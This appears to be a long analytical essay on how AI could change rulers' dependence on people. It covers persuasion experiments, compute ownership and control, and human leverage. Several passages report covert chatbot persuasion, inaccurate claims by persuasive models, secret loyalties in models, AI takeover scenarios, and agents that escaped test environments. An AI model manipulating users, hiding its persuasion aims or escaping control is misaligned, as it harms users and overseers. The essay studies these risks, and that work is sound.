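Wuttke, Rauchfleisch and Jungherr (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Government*, tested how people respond to hearing about the drawbacks of government AI. They showed 1,198 people in the UK descriptions of how the state handles taxes, welfare claims and bail. In some descriptions only human officials did the work, while others included AI and explained its benefits. Some of the AI descriptions also warned that the state would come to depend on the system, that people could not properly challenge its decisions, or that nobody could see how it reached them.

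| Description | Feeling of lost control (1 to 7) |
|---|---|
| Human officials | 4.14 |
| AI, benefits only | about 4.5 |
| AI, with a warning about challenging decisions | 5.36 |
| AI, with a warning about dependence | 5.43 |
| AI, with a warning about secrecy | 5.43 |

Reading only about AI's benefits raised trust in government from 3.21 to 3.71, even though people also felt less in control. Each warning lowered trust below its level with human officials. The pattern was similar for taxes, welfare and bail, so the stakes of the decision seem to have mattered less than whether people could understand it, challenge it and reverse the reliance on AI. But no group read a similar warning about human officials, who can also be secretive and hard to challenge. The experiment shows that people dislike these faults, but not whether they dislike them more in AI.

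In an experiment on police decisions, *Artificial fairness?* found that people trusted human decisions more than algorithmic ones, but that trust depended more on whether a decision succeeded than on who or what made it. The preference for humans came almost entirely from decisions about areas rather than individuals. When a decision about an individual turned out well, the average trust scores were 0.38 for a human and 0.32 for an algorithm, on a scale where zero is roughly average. A ruler whose software performs well might therefore win acceptance for some uses of it, though a run of visible mistakes could quickly end that acceptance.

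Even a good decision usually leaves somebody worse off. *For Me or Against Me?* argues that whether people think an AI or a human is fairer depends partly on whether the outcome favours them. Explanations may help those who lose to accept the outcome. *A Methodological Framework and Questionnaire for Investigating Perceived Algorithmic Fairness* (2025) describes a study in which clear, individual reasons made both human and automated decisions seem fairer and considerably narrowed the gap between them. People interviewed for *AI and Collective Decisions* (2026) were also more willing to accept an outcome if it seemed justified and transparent, and this mattered more than whether they agreed with it. Several thought a bare majority was not a sufficient reason.

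AI can write an individual explanation for every claimant, which few offices have the staff to do. The explanation might make a refusal easier to accept even if it had little to do with how the system reached its decision.

All these experiments measure opinions, mostly about hypothetical decisions in democracies. Someone who calls an automated tax bill illegitimate may still pay it, and someone who approves of automated welfare in a survey may feel differently when her own payments stop. The experiments are better evidence of what people would complain about than of whether they would disobey.

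### Persuasion by conversation

AI can also change what people think of their rulers, whoever makes the decisions. *How will advanced AI systems impact democracy?*, a 2024 review by Summerfield, Argyle and colleagues, concluded that AI could cheaply write political messages about as persuasive as those written by people. Later research has focused on conversations, in which AI can answer each person's objections.

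*AI chatbots can persuade voters* (Vargiu and Nai, 2025) describes an experiment that Lin and colleagues ran before the 2024 American presidential election. More than 2,300 people chatted with an AI model that argued for Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. The conversations moved support towards the model's candidate by about 2–3 points on a 100-point scale, more than an average political advertisement does. About a third of the effect remained a month later. According to Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025), the participants knew that the AI would try to persuade them, so the effect did not depend on hiding its purpose.

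Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, had 76,977 people in the UK talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 political issues. People's opinions on policies shifted by about 9 points on average. A month after conversations with GPT-4o, one of the models, between 36% and 42% of the effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the person added less than one point. Models persuaded people more when told to use facts and evidence than when told to tell stories or appeal to people's morals.

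The models persuaded people mainly by making many factual claims. In the most persuasive set-ups, they made about 22 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with averages of about 6 claims and 16%. When Hackenburg and colleagues told one model to make things up, it became no more persuasive, so the errors seem to have been a by-product of making so many claims.

This technique may suit AI better than people. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) matched AI against elite competitive debaters, including four world champions. The debaters chose the issues, prepared for about eight hours and could win up to £1,000, but AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further. AI lost its advantage when it had to write at human speed and length, though the debaters had also had extra coaching by then. The limits cut AI's factual claims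 from about 37 to 12 per conversation. Participants could hardly tell when a persuader's claims were false.

A ruler could therefore replace many professional persuaders with AI, at least in writing. But after five to ten months, the effect of AI had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable. Conversations can also change what people do. Compared with a conversation about something else, AI increased donations to Save the Children by more than three times as much as professional canvassers did. About four and a half months later, however, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

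People in these experiments were usually paid to discuss politics. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested persuasion on people who were using a chatbot for ordinary purposes. They randomly assigned 3,160 American voters who had already used their chatbot for a month to either a persuasive or a normal version. For eight weeks, the persuasive version quietly argued against each user's opinion of universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever a conversation offered a natural opening. Some of the people who used the normal version then had one openly persuasive conversation about basic income.

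The eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved them by 0.36. On a yes-or-no vote, that would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. The hidden campaign failed largely because the subject seldom came up. After five weeks, only a third of its targets had seen any mention of basic income. Velez and colleagues then added economic news and suggested topics to the home page, but 40% still never saw a mention.

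Some researchers conclude that earlier experiments probably overstate the danger to democracies, because a chatbot cannot force people to have a persuasive conversation with it. This argument is convincing when the chatbot belongs to a company that could lose customers. But a dictator can require schoolchildren and civil servants to talk to an AI tutor every week, and can block chatbots that disagree with it. His subjects might learn to recite the right answers without believing them, as people have done under compulsory ideologies. None of these experiments tested whether AI can convince people that a ruler has a right to rule, which may be much harder than changing their minds about a policy such as basic income.

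### Dictators who want to look competent

Many modern dictators already rely more on persuasion than on terror. The economist Sergei Guriev and the political scientist Daniel Treisman call them *spin dictators* in a 2022 book of that name. A spin dictator tries to convince people that he governs well, rather than frightening them openly as Stalin did. He holds elections and wins them, allows a few critical newspapers with small audiences, and jails opponents on charges such as tax fraud rather than for their politics. Guriev and Treisman name Lee Kuan Yew of Singapore and Alberto Fujimori of Peru among the pioneers. By their count, about half of the dictators who took power in the 2000s ruled this way.

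In their theory, most people judge a ruler by their living standards and by what they hear, while a small informed elite knows how competent he is. An incompetent ruler has to buy the elite's silence or censor them, and also pay for propaganda, which can be expensive. Fujimori's intelligence chief, Vladimiro Montesinos, kept records of his bribes, and the economists John McMillan and Pablo Zoido found that a television owner typically got about a hundred times as much as a politician. In 2000, a small cable channel that Montesinos did not control broadcast a video of him bribing a congressman, and Fujimori's government collapsed within months.

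AI could lower several of these costs. It can produce favourable news without journalists, measure public opinion, and find the few posts that might do real damage, so that censors can remove them without most people noticing. It could also improve public services, which would make the ruler look more competent partly because his government had become more competent. It does less to silence people who know the truth, and it may increase their number by helping ordinary citizens read budgets and contracts. Someone in Montesinos's position today would also have to worry about what people could learn about him from foreign chatbots.

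Cheap praise can also become worthless. Suppose people think that 40% of rulers are competent, and that every competent ruler gets good press. If only half of the incompetent ones can afford good press, the chance that a praised ruler is competent is:

0.4 / (0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5) ≈ 57%

If AI lets every incompetent ruler buy good press, the chance that a praised ruler is competent falls back to 40%, and people learn nothing from praise. This assumes that they realise how cheap praise has become. Until they do, an incompetent ruler gains from the praise.

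AI might also lead dictators back to terror. Guriev and Treisman think spin spread partly because modern economies need educated, creative workers, whom open terror drives away or makes less productive. If AI did that work, a ruler would lose less by using terror. Automated surveillance would also make terror easier to carry out, so a dictator might give up spin even though AI had made spin easier too.

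### Lepore's artificial state

The American historian Jill Lepore thinks machines themselves are becoming a source of authority. In *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026), she defines the artificial state as "the rule of humans by machines manufactured by corporations", according to Szalai's review of the book, *Rule by automation* (2026). Lepore traces it to a sensible wish to make government run smoothly, which led from counting people in a census to giving them identification numbers and then to predicting their behavior.

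Jill Lepore connects forms of government with forms of knowledge. Monarchies relied on religious mystery and republics on facts that citizens could discuss, while what she calls the artificial state relies on data and prediction. People are again supposed to defer to something they cannot understand, because machines seem to offer knowledge that humans cannot reach. Lepore calls this "mystification". Harvard FAS's *Jill Lepore on history, dangers of ‘the artificial state’* reports that she took inspiration from Arendt, who saw that totalitarianism and automation both make people superfluous. Lepore thinks a handful of billionaires actually steer the system and citizens can still take back control. She points to growing opposition to the technology, such as a proposed moratorium on data centres in New York.

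Szalai admires much of the book but finds its picture of older democracy sentimental, since a badly paid worker rushing to vote may feel little of the communal spirit that Lepore describes. The experiments on government decisions also give only limited support to the idea of mystification. British participants liked efficient AI but felt less in control, and when they learned that nobody could see how the system decided, they trusted the government less rather than deferring to the system. But people may also go along with systems they dislike because they see no alternative, and such resignation can sustain a government for a long time.

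Lepore objects to the artificial state on moral as well as historical grounds. Porchlight Books' *The Rise and Fall of the Artificial State* (2026) quotes her calling it "government without consent, even government without humans". By that standard, popularity would not be enough to make it rightful. The British philosopher Bernard Williams gave a reason in *In the Beginning Was the Deed* (2005), arguing that people's acceptance of a justification for power does not count in its favour if the same power coerced them into accepting it. If a ruler bans every teacher except his own AI tutor, and children grow up believing that he deserves to rule, their belief is no evidence that he has the right to, even though it helps him govern.

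### Whether a ruler with automated force needs belief

Weber thought a regime could drop even the pretence of legitimacy if the ruler and his staff had the same interests and everyone else was helpless. But the ruler would still need some way to keep his staff loyal, much as Hume's sultan had to win over his guards. Obedient machines would shrink the staff, and with it the number of people who have to believe his rule is rightful. A ruler with such machines might still want his subjects to love him, out of vanity or in case the machines failed, but he would not have to offer them much in return.

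Foreign governments may still care whether a ruler seems legitimate. In 2019 Britain stopped recognising Nicolás Maduro as president of Venezuela, and his government then lost access to more than a billion dollars' worth of gold held at the Bank of England. The loss hurt him, but he stayed in power for years afterwards. Governments also tend to recognise whoever serves their interests, so a ruler with something valuable to sell may not need to seem legitimate to them.

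Belief in the ruler's right to rule probably matters more among the few people who still work closely with him. He can pay them, but a small group of irreplaceable engineers can demand a great deal. Those who think he is entitled to their obedience may settle for less. They also need to know whose orders to follow if he falls ill or a rival claims his office.

The problem is worst when the ruler dies. Andrej Kokkonen and Anders Sundell found in a 2014 study of European monarchies between 1000 and 1800 that kings were less likely to lose their thrones where the eldest son inherited. Everyone knew who would rule next, so the elite had less reason to plot, and the heir could wait his turn. Guards that obey whoever has the right password cannot create that agreement about who rules next. If the ruler's family and generals do not accept the same heir, each of them has a reason to get the password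 before the others do.

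## Control of chips, model weights and AI systems

A ruler who replaces soldiers and clerks with AI depends on whoever controls the *compute* (the hardware that trains and runs AI systems) and the *model weights* (the learned numbers that make up a trained model). For example, an heir who gets the password to a dead ruler's robot guards still needs the robots to work, and the models that direct them may run on chips in a distant data centre. Other people make those chips, own the building and supply its electricity.

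### From a chip to a working agent

A developer trains a model by running calculations on thousands of chips, adjusting the weights until the model gives better answers. The finished weights are just a file. In *Is a compute crunch coming?*, the research organisation Epoch AI (2026) puts the weights of Kimi K2.6, a large model from the Chinese company Moonshot, at about 500 gigabytes, which would fit on a portable drive.

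To use a model, an operator loads its weights into the memory of a group of chips. The model reads a whole request at once but writes its reply one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The chips have to go through the weights again for each new token, so operators process requests together so that one pass serves many users.

An AI agent runs the same model in a loop. The model writes an instruction such as "open this tax return", ordinary software carries it out and returns the result, and the model writes the next instruction. The chips must store a record of everything the agent has read, so an agent partway through a long job takes up far more capacity than a chatbot answering a short question.

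People outside the ruler's government may be able to interrupt this at several stages:

| Stage | Who can interrupt it | When the agents would stop |
|---|---|---|
| Making and selling chips | Chip designers, factories, governments that license exports | Not until the chips wear out |
| Power and cooling | Power companies, the data centre's operator, saboteurs | Once any backup power runs out |
| Use of the chips | The company that owns them, or a government that can give it orders | Within minutes |
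| Use of the weights | The developer | At once if the developer runs the model; perhaps never if the ruler has a copy |
| Instructions to the agents | Whoever has the operator's passwords | At once |

If chip makers stop selling to a ruler, he keeps the agents he has but falls behind rivals who can still buy chips. The world's capacity to run agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, according to Epoch AI's *AI chips*. If a ruler and his rival started with equal capacity, and only the rival's grew at that rate while the ruler's stayed the same, the ruler would have less than a quarter of the rival's capacity a year later.

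Large data centres are also hard to hide. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* estimates their electricity needs partly from satellite images of cooling equipment. Computers at a site in Abilene, Texas, can draw about 824 megawatts, roughly what the city of San Diego uses on average. A ruler could surround such a site with guards, but if the guards were robots that depended on its chips, cutting the site's power would disable them too.

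### How many agents one data centre could run

The Stargate data center in Abilene cost about $31 billion, and its chips run AI for OpenAI. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* estimates that the first of the site's eight buildings holds 50,000 of Nvidia's GB200 chips. If the other buildings have about the same capacity, the site has the equivalent of 400,000 GB200s.

Epoch AI's article on the compute crunch estimates what 3.4 million recent Nvidia chips could do if they all ran Kimi K2.6. They could write about 6 billion tokens a second if the model had to read 25,000 tokens for each request, which is typical of a coding agent. If it had to read 128,000 tokens, they could write only 500 million. That works out at about 1,765 or 147 tokens a second for each chip. At 35 tokens a second for each agent, roughly the slowest speed that users find acceptable, Abilene could run:

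400,000 × 147 / 35 ≈ 1.7 million agents on long jobs

400,000 × 1,765 / 35 ≈ 20 million agents on shorter ones

The best models would probably allow fewer. Epoch AI guesses that Kimi K2.6 is much smaller than OpenAI's GPT-5.5. If a larger model needed five times as much capacity per token, the range would fall to between 340,000 and 4 million. OpenAI may also want some of the chips for training.

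The number of people these agents could replace is harder to estimate. According to Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy?*, GPT-5 uses between 800,000 and 8 million tokens to do software work that would take a person eight hours. An agent that writes 35 tokens a second around the clock produces about 3 million a day, so it might do the work of 0.4 to 4 people. On that basis, 1.7 million agents could do the work of between 600,000 and 6 million people, but only on tasks that AI can do. Epoch AI's own estimate for all of OpenAI's hardware in 2025 was 7 million workers, with a range from 400,000 to about 300 million, so these figures are only a rough guide to scale.

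That scale is still large compared with any secret police. The Stasi had one employee or informant for every 60 East Germans. With 1.7 million agents, there would have been one for every nine or ten, and whoever ran the site could have given them all new instructions at once.

### Who owns the chips

Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle together owned 71% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024, according to Epoch AI. Stead and Hobbs put the share of Amazon, Microsoft and Google alone at over two-thirds, which is probably too high because it would leave almost nothing for Meta and Oracle. The five companies' share has risen even as the computing power of the chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, Epoch AI reports.

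The companies with the best-known models own few of these chips. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* reports that OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their compute from cloud companies. Anthropic spent almost $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023, according to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10–15% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025, and that the five developers with the most compute probably used less than half between them. A government in a dispute with all five could still look for chips elsewhere, but it would also need a model to run on them.

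Epoch AI estimates that 72% of AI compute since 2022 has ended up in the United States and about 10% in China, including chips that China makes itself. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* describes a large Chinese data centre with 8% of the computing power and 21% of the electricity capacity of the data centre in Abilene, Texas. With the same chips, the Chinese site would need more than 2,100 megawatts to match Abilene's computing power. China might find the electricity, but it would also need over twelve times as many chips, and Huawei is short of the advanced memory that goes into them. Epoch AI estimates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times as much of this memory as it could get at home in 2028, its output would be only about 11% of Nvidia's.

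American export policy can therefore change China's position quickly. If the United States sold China three million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, China would get more computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029, according to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*. Chinese companies can also rent chips abroad. Chips already in China will keep working if American policy changes, but the foreign owner of rented chips can cut the customer off, and the owner's government can order it to. A country that wants to keep its leverage would therefore rather rent out chips than sell them.

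### Owning, operating, commanding and influencing

Several parties can control one AI system in different ways. At the Abilene data center, Oracle owns the chips and can stop OpenAI from using them, but that does not let it tell OpenAI's models what to do. OpenAI decides what the models do, as long as it has somewhere to run them. The American government can give both companies legal orders, though it may struggle to check whether they have obeyed. An insider who had given the models a secret loyalty could influence them without any of the three knowing.

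Some AI developers rent data centres from their competitors. Epoch AI lists SpaceXAI, which develops its own models, as the owner of the Colossus 1 data centre, and Anthropic as its user. A ruler who got AI from Anthropic might therefore also depend on SpaceXAI, even without a contract with it.

The dispute between Anthropic and the Department of Defense in early 2026, which Stead and Hobbs call a "warning shot", involved several of these kinds of control. As the developer, Anthropic could refuse some uses of Claude, and the government had legal authority to ban the company's products. But American forces were already using Claude and couldn't remove it quickly, so in the short run the people with a working system mattered more than the government's own ban.

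Anthropic's refusal also hurt the department less because OpenAI and Google were willing to supply their models. Under Emerson's rule, Anthropic would have had much more power if its model had been far better than theirs, but the government would then have had more reason to take over the company.

Officials can also lose control without an open dispute. In *Compute-Sovereignty Capture*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) argue that authorities could keep their legal powers, and even own the hardware, yet lose the practical ability to stop what runs on it. They analyse only a hypothetical system.

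### Could a company overpower a government?

Ajeya Cotra, who writes about the risks of advanced AI, thinks one company could become stronger than the state. In *Could a company overpower nations?*, Cotra (2026) starts by noting that people increasingly need AI to protect them from AI. Software companies already use it to find and fix weaknesses before attackers can exploit them, and police may one day need it to stop drones from hunting people down.

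This need not give any one company much power while several offer models of similar quality. But if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become a huge lead in capability. Suppose one could measure capability by a single number. If that number doubled every year, a company three months ahead would have a lead of 19%:

2^(3/12) ≈ 1.19

If it doubled every month, the same three months would put the company eight times ahead:

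2³ = 8

Other AIs might then not be good enough to check what the leading company's AI was doing. Cotra thinks the company could threaten even the American military, through the same secret loyalties or exclusive access that Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe as routes to a coup. This is her judgement about a possible future, and she says much depends on how fast AI improves.

A reader using the name Linch replied that the government is much more likely to nationalise AI companies, partly or completely. The president's officials could then control which models the companies released and what values they trained into them. For now, this seems the better guess about the United States. American police and courts can reach the leading companies' staff and many of the chips they rent, and no AI company has an army to defend them. To overpower the state, a company would have to get far ahead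 before officials understood what was happening.

A government that seized an AI company would still need people who knew how to run its models, and they might refuse to help. Their refusal would matter less if AI already did most of the company's work. Automation could therefore make a company both more powerful and easier to seize.

Governments outside the United States have less power over American AI companies. Kenya's president cannot nationalise OpenAI, and may depend both on the company and on the US government's willingness to let it sell to Kenya. Companies and governments may also work together. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Rose Hadshar imagines AI companies, chip suppliers and their home governments pulling ahead of everyone else.

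Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues for democratic government over private control because a very capable AI from a private company would by default answer to the chief executive or the largest shareholders, who represent a small part of society. This is a good reason to keep companies under democratic control, but it does not justify a dictator taking one over.

Cotra does not expect to solve the problem by keeping several companies level. That would be hard to arrange, and a close race would leave each company less time to make its AI safe. She is more interested in two rules, which an outside body would have to enforce:

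- Companies would have to sell access to any model they used internally.
- They would have to train their models to obey the law rather than the company, and stop anyone, including the chief executive, from secretly changing that.

Selling the best model would reduce a company's advantage without ending it. If the company kept nine-tenths of its computing capacity for itself, it would have nine times as many equally good agents as all its customers together. Selling the model could also give criminals a better hacking tool. Training models to obey the law would restrain a chief executive more than a ruler, who may be able to change the law.

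### What open weights spread

Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. Users with a copy can run the model without the developer's permission and train it to stop refusing requests. They can also keep their copy if the developer goes bankrupt or a government bans the model. This would suit a ruler who doesn't trust foreign suppliers, as well as opponents who want to keep their plans from an AI provider.

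Open models are usually somewhat behind the best closed ones. In May 2026 Kimi K2.6, then the most capable open model on Epoch AI's general index, scored about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5 had the previous August. In October 2026 Epoch AI put the gap in hacking and other cyber skills at six to seven months. A gap of that length would matter much more if progress sped up as Cotra fears.

Publishing the weights also doesn't distribute the chips. Abilene cost about $78,000 for each of its 400,000 chips, including the buildings, so a rack of 72 would cost about $5.6 million at the same rate. By the earlier estimates, a rack could run between 300 and 3,600 agents. An opposition movement that could afford a rack would have the same model as a state with a data center the size of Abilene, but the state could run over 5,000 times as many agents.

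How much a state's advantage in chips matters depends on the task. A few hundred AI agents can translate leaflets or go through a ministry's accounts, but reading a whole country's messages takes millions. Open weights could therefore help a movement organise without enabling it to watch the state as closely as the state watches its people. As models become cheaper to run, both sides will get more agents for their money, but the state's advantage in chips will remain just as large.

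Users of open weights also depend on the developer for new models. If the developer stopped publishing them, users could still adapt the version they had, but few could afford to train a much better one. A ruler whose police relied on open models would then have to find a new supplier or let his AI fall behind.

### Is compute a new base of power?

Most rulers can still manage with very little AI compute. Owning chips does not by itself bring in taxes or intimidate anyone, so for now compute is better seen as a way to obtain the five older bases of power.

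A ruler can use compute, like money, to support whichever base of power he needs most. The same chips can assess taxes in the morning and search people's messages in the afternoon, whereas tax clerks would be bad at surveillance. A ruler with spare computing capacity could use it to respond to a sudden revolt without recruiting or training anyone.

A ruler who rents compute might not get extra capacity when he needs it. Epoch AI estimates that the world's capacity to run models is growing about 3.4-fold a year, while demand is growing roughly tenfold. Anthropic has already cut customers' allowances at busy times. In a shortage, a company could do a great deal of harm to a government by putting other customers' requests first, even if it never cut off the government's access.

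Compute would itself become a base of power if a ruler automated so much that he could no longer govern without it. His bases of power would then be more likely to fail together. Tax officers can keep working when soldiers mutiny, but if both jobs ran on the same chips, a power cut or a hostile supplier could stop both at once. The ruler could reduce this risk by using separate data centres with different owners, but he would have more suppliers to keep on good terms with and more buildings to protect.

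## Reasons to expect that rulers will still need people

There are several reasons to doubt that AI will make large numbers of people dispensable to rulers. One is that even a ruler who spread his government over several data centres would need someone to repair their cooling pumps. Better AI would remove some of these reasons, but others would remain however capable AI became.

### Ten people who can mend a power station

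A single job that machines can't do may hold up all the work that they can. Suppose a power station has 100 workers. Ninety of them order fuel, watch gauges and adjust the boilers, and the other ten repair whatever breaks. Software then takes over the work of the 90. If the ten repairers go on strike, the station runs until a serious fault stops it. If such faults come at random, one every ten days on average, the chance that the station is still running after 30 days is:

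e^(−30/10) ≈ 0.05, or 5%

The chance would rise only to 22% if robots could fix half of the faults, and to 74% if they could fix nine in ten. The repairers would therefore keep most of their leverage until robots could do nearly all of their work.

Automation would make it easier for the ruler to find other repairers, because the 90 people who lost their jobs know the station and need work. If he could train some of them in 30 days, the strike would leave him without electricity for about 20 days on average, after which the strikers would have no bargaining power.

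The argument is stronger for a whole country, which needs people in its mines, chip plants, railways and sewers as well as its power stations. A ruler could replace every clerk and still depend on millions of manual workers. But being needed does not always bring power, as Weber observed about slaves. Armed machines could force people to dig coal, but forcing an electrician to do good work would be harder, since a guard may not notice a badly wired switch until it fails.

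In late 2026, robots had barely begun to do work of this kind. The research firm IDC estimates that manufacturers shipped close to 25,000 humanoid robots in the first half of the year, more than in all of 2025 (Sellers 2026, *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs*). Only about 30% went into real-world work, and the rest to places such as laboratories, schools and exhibitions. The best-known working robots each do one task in one controlled area. At a BMW plant in South Carolina, for example, humanoid robots loaded sheet-metal parts for 11 months.

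Many installed humanoid robots do no useful work. Nexithon Technologies' *The Humanoid Deployment Ledger* (2026) cites an estimate by the founder of the robotics company LinkerBot that customers installed about 20,000 humanoids in 2025, but that only a few thousand are working. Agility Robotics, which has the longest commercial record in the field, had revenue of $174,362 in the first half of 2026. The logistics company GXO plans to use up to 1,000 humanoids in its warehouses over four years if trials succeed, according to Robotics & Automation News' *GXO and Apptronik plan rollout of up to 1,000 humanoid robots* (2026).

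Ordinary industrial robots are far more common. Factories installed 542,000 of them in 2024, according to IFR's *Global Robot Demand in Factories Doubles Over 10 Years* (2025). But most of them stay in one place and repeat the same movements, so they can weld a car but can't go down a mine to find out why a pump has stopped.

Robots are improving quickly, though. *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Salvador, 2026) describes a test in which humanoids made by the company Figure tried to fold towels, make beds and tidy living rooms in 30 unfamiliar homes. They finished the whole task in 56% of trials, compared with 9% for a model trained without Figure's dataset of human behaviour. This fits the blogger theahura's argument, in *AI is not a normal technology* (2026), that companies can automate almost any task by paying people to be recorded doing it. If so, an employer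 could pay the ten repairers to wear cameras and use the recordings to train robots to replace them. But a 56% success rate is still far too low for a power station, and repairing boilers is harder than folding towels.

Manufacturers would also have to make far more robots. IDC expects them to ship over 750,000 humanoids a year by 2030. At that rate, building one for each of ten million manual workers would take about 13 years. Tesla alone hopes to make 20,000 a week eventually, and robots that could build other robots would speed up production further. Physical work could therefore protect people's leverage for many years, but only until robots were cheap, skilled and numerous.

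According to *Let them eat Nvidia chips* (2026), the economist Noah Smith argues that people might keep their jobs even if AI could do them better, because chips and electricity would still be scarce. Suppose an AI agent adds $100 a day to a ruler's income by designing medicines, or $30 by doing paperwork, while a human clerk adds $20 by doing paperwork. A ruler without enough chips for both jobs would put his agents to work on medicines and keep the clerk. But if the paperwork were vital and she went on strike, he could move an agent to it and lose the $100 a day that agent earned from medicines, so her strike could never cost him more than that. People may therefore have jobs in an automated economy without having much leverage.

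### Why governments may be slow to use AI

A ruler who could buy all the robots and software he wanted would still have to reorganise his government around them. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI will take decades to transform the economy and society. They still consider AI important, and compare it to electricity.

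Narayanan and Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, turning it into a product, and adopting the product. Researchers may invent a better language model in months, and companies may soon sell products based on it. But the people who buy those products have to learn new habits, redesign jobs and sometimes change the law. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* (2025), they point out that air traffic control still relies on technology from the middle of the twentieth century, although the consequences of failing to modernise it are obvious. A more capable AI model would not remove obstacles of this kind, because they lie outside the model.

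They also warn against confusing access to AI with use of it. Nearly a year after ChatGPT first offered models that "think" before they answer, fewer than 1% of users chose them on any given day. Likewise, the Shenzhen district that gave an AI model to 20,000 civil servants may not have changed how most of them work.

The two have continued to defend this view. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, predict that AI will keep improving quickly, but that people and organisations will limit how fast society changes. AI might speed up the discovery of a drug, for example, but clinical trials would still take years. They also see a growing gap between AI's performance on tasks whose answers are easy to check and on open-ended tasks. When they tested whether AI agents could do open-ended AI research, expert reviewers rejected the agents' papers.

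OpenAI's agents still fail at many of the company's research tasks. But their success rate on the shorter tasks doubled between March and October 2026, so the evidence that rulers will still need people could soon be out of date.

Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI achieves recursive self-improvement by automating the research that produces better AI. *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan 2026) defends their framework "unless and until" something like this makes AI's future effects very different from its past ones. Narayanan still doubts that any laboratory achievement would suddenly put everyone out of work. That seems right about the first few months, but AI that could also redesign an office, train the staff and write the new rules would remove some of the obstacles to its own adoption.

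A ruler can also remove obstacles that slow private firms. A hospital has to obey licensing laws and may face lawsuits, but a dictator can change the law and forbid the lawsuits. Unger and Narayanan (2026) argue in *Steering AI Beyond Automation* that AI could develop in ways that help people work instead of replacing them, and that some attempts to automate all human labour are unpromising on technical and economic grounds. This is a good argument for a business that wants to maximise its profits, but a ruler who fears his officials may be willing to automate at a loss. He might pay $130 for software that does $100 worth of their work, because the extra $30 buys him some independence from them.

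Slow adoption also protects people's jobs better than it protects their leverage over rulers, because under Emerson's rule an available alternative reduces that leverage even if the ruler never uses it. An AI system that would take ten years to install is a poor alternative during a strike, but one that another ministry already uses could weaken officials who still have their jobs.

### What Steckler's army shows about rulers

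Armed forces may be the slowest part of a government to change. In *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios*, Steckler (2026) draws on his experience as an American company commander in charge of about $400 million worth of attack helicopters, drones and other equipment. He disputes the fear that rogue AI will use military force to overthrow governments. He argues that AI would have to take over existing weapons, build its own, or convince armed forces not to fight back.

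Taking over existing weapons would be very hard today. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, and people operate most of its equipment, which is guarded and not connected to the internet. Steckler thinks AI agents could have disabled almost none of his company's equipment, even with complete control of the internet and the power grid. Most "AI-enabled" drones still have human pilots, and a crew has to switch them on or load them onto a catapult.

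He does not expect the armed forces to replace all this quickly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns made them obsolete. The Defense Department used floppy disks from the 1970s in its nuclear command system until 2019.

Steckler accepts that AI might overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it unlikely to overcome them all. If AI had an even chance of overcoming each of five independent obstacles, it would overcome all five only about 3% of the time. But the obstacles may not be independent. An AI system capable of designing better weapons would probably also be better at persuading generals, so the chance of overcoming every obstacle could be much higher.

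Some of these obstacles would also hold back a human ruler who wanted to do without soldiers, while others would not:

| Obstacle | Rogue AI | Ruler who already commands the army |
|---|---|---|
| Weapons are offline and under guard | Has to get past the guards | Can order the guards to hand them over |
| Weapons need crews | Has to deceive, pay or threaten the crews | Needs the crews to obey |
| Armed forces change slowly | Has to wait for weapons it can control | Also has to wait, but can choose what to buy first |
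| People may refuse to give AI control | Has to persuade them | Can give the order himself |

Steckler's best point about human rulers is that they will need crews until they have replaced the weapons that require them. This could take a long time in a force as large as the American one. But his examples of slow change come from the United States, which had no enemy at its borders. Delivery robots have spread rapidly in Ukraine's army, which shows that armed forces can adopt new machines quickly when their survival depends on it.

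A ruler may also need far fewer machines to stay in power than to win a war. Coups have succeeded with a few battalions, and a few thousand obedient robots in the capital might be enough to stop one. The rest of the army could keep its helicopters and their human crews. Soldiers would still have some leverage in a war, but they would be less likely to succeed in removing the ruler.

### A dictator who trusts his AI

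A ruler with more robots and faster ministries would still not know whether his AI was loyal. He can keep human guards in check by playing them off against each other or threatening their families, but the threat of prison does not deter software. Steckler himself notes that AI agents escaped test environments, hacked companies and probed government websites in 2026. The guardianship dilemma, in which a force strong enough to protect a ruler is also strong enough to remove him, could therefore apply to the machines as well as to the people who maintain them.

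The historian Yuval Noah Harari thinks dictators are especially vulnerable to this danger. In Spotmedia's interview *AI is not all good news for dictators*, he argues that an AI that learned to manipulate an American president might still face opposition from Congress, the Supreme Court, state governors and the media, while in a dictatorship it might have to manipulate only one person. In remarks on archive.tw's *Yuval Noah Harari* page, he says the one thing missing is for "the people higher up to develop enough trust in the algorithm".

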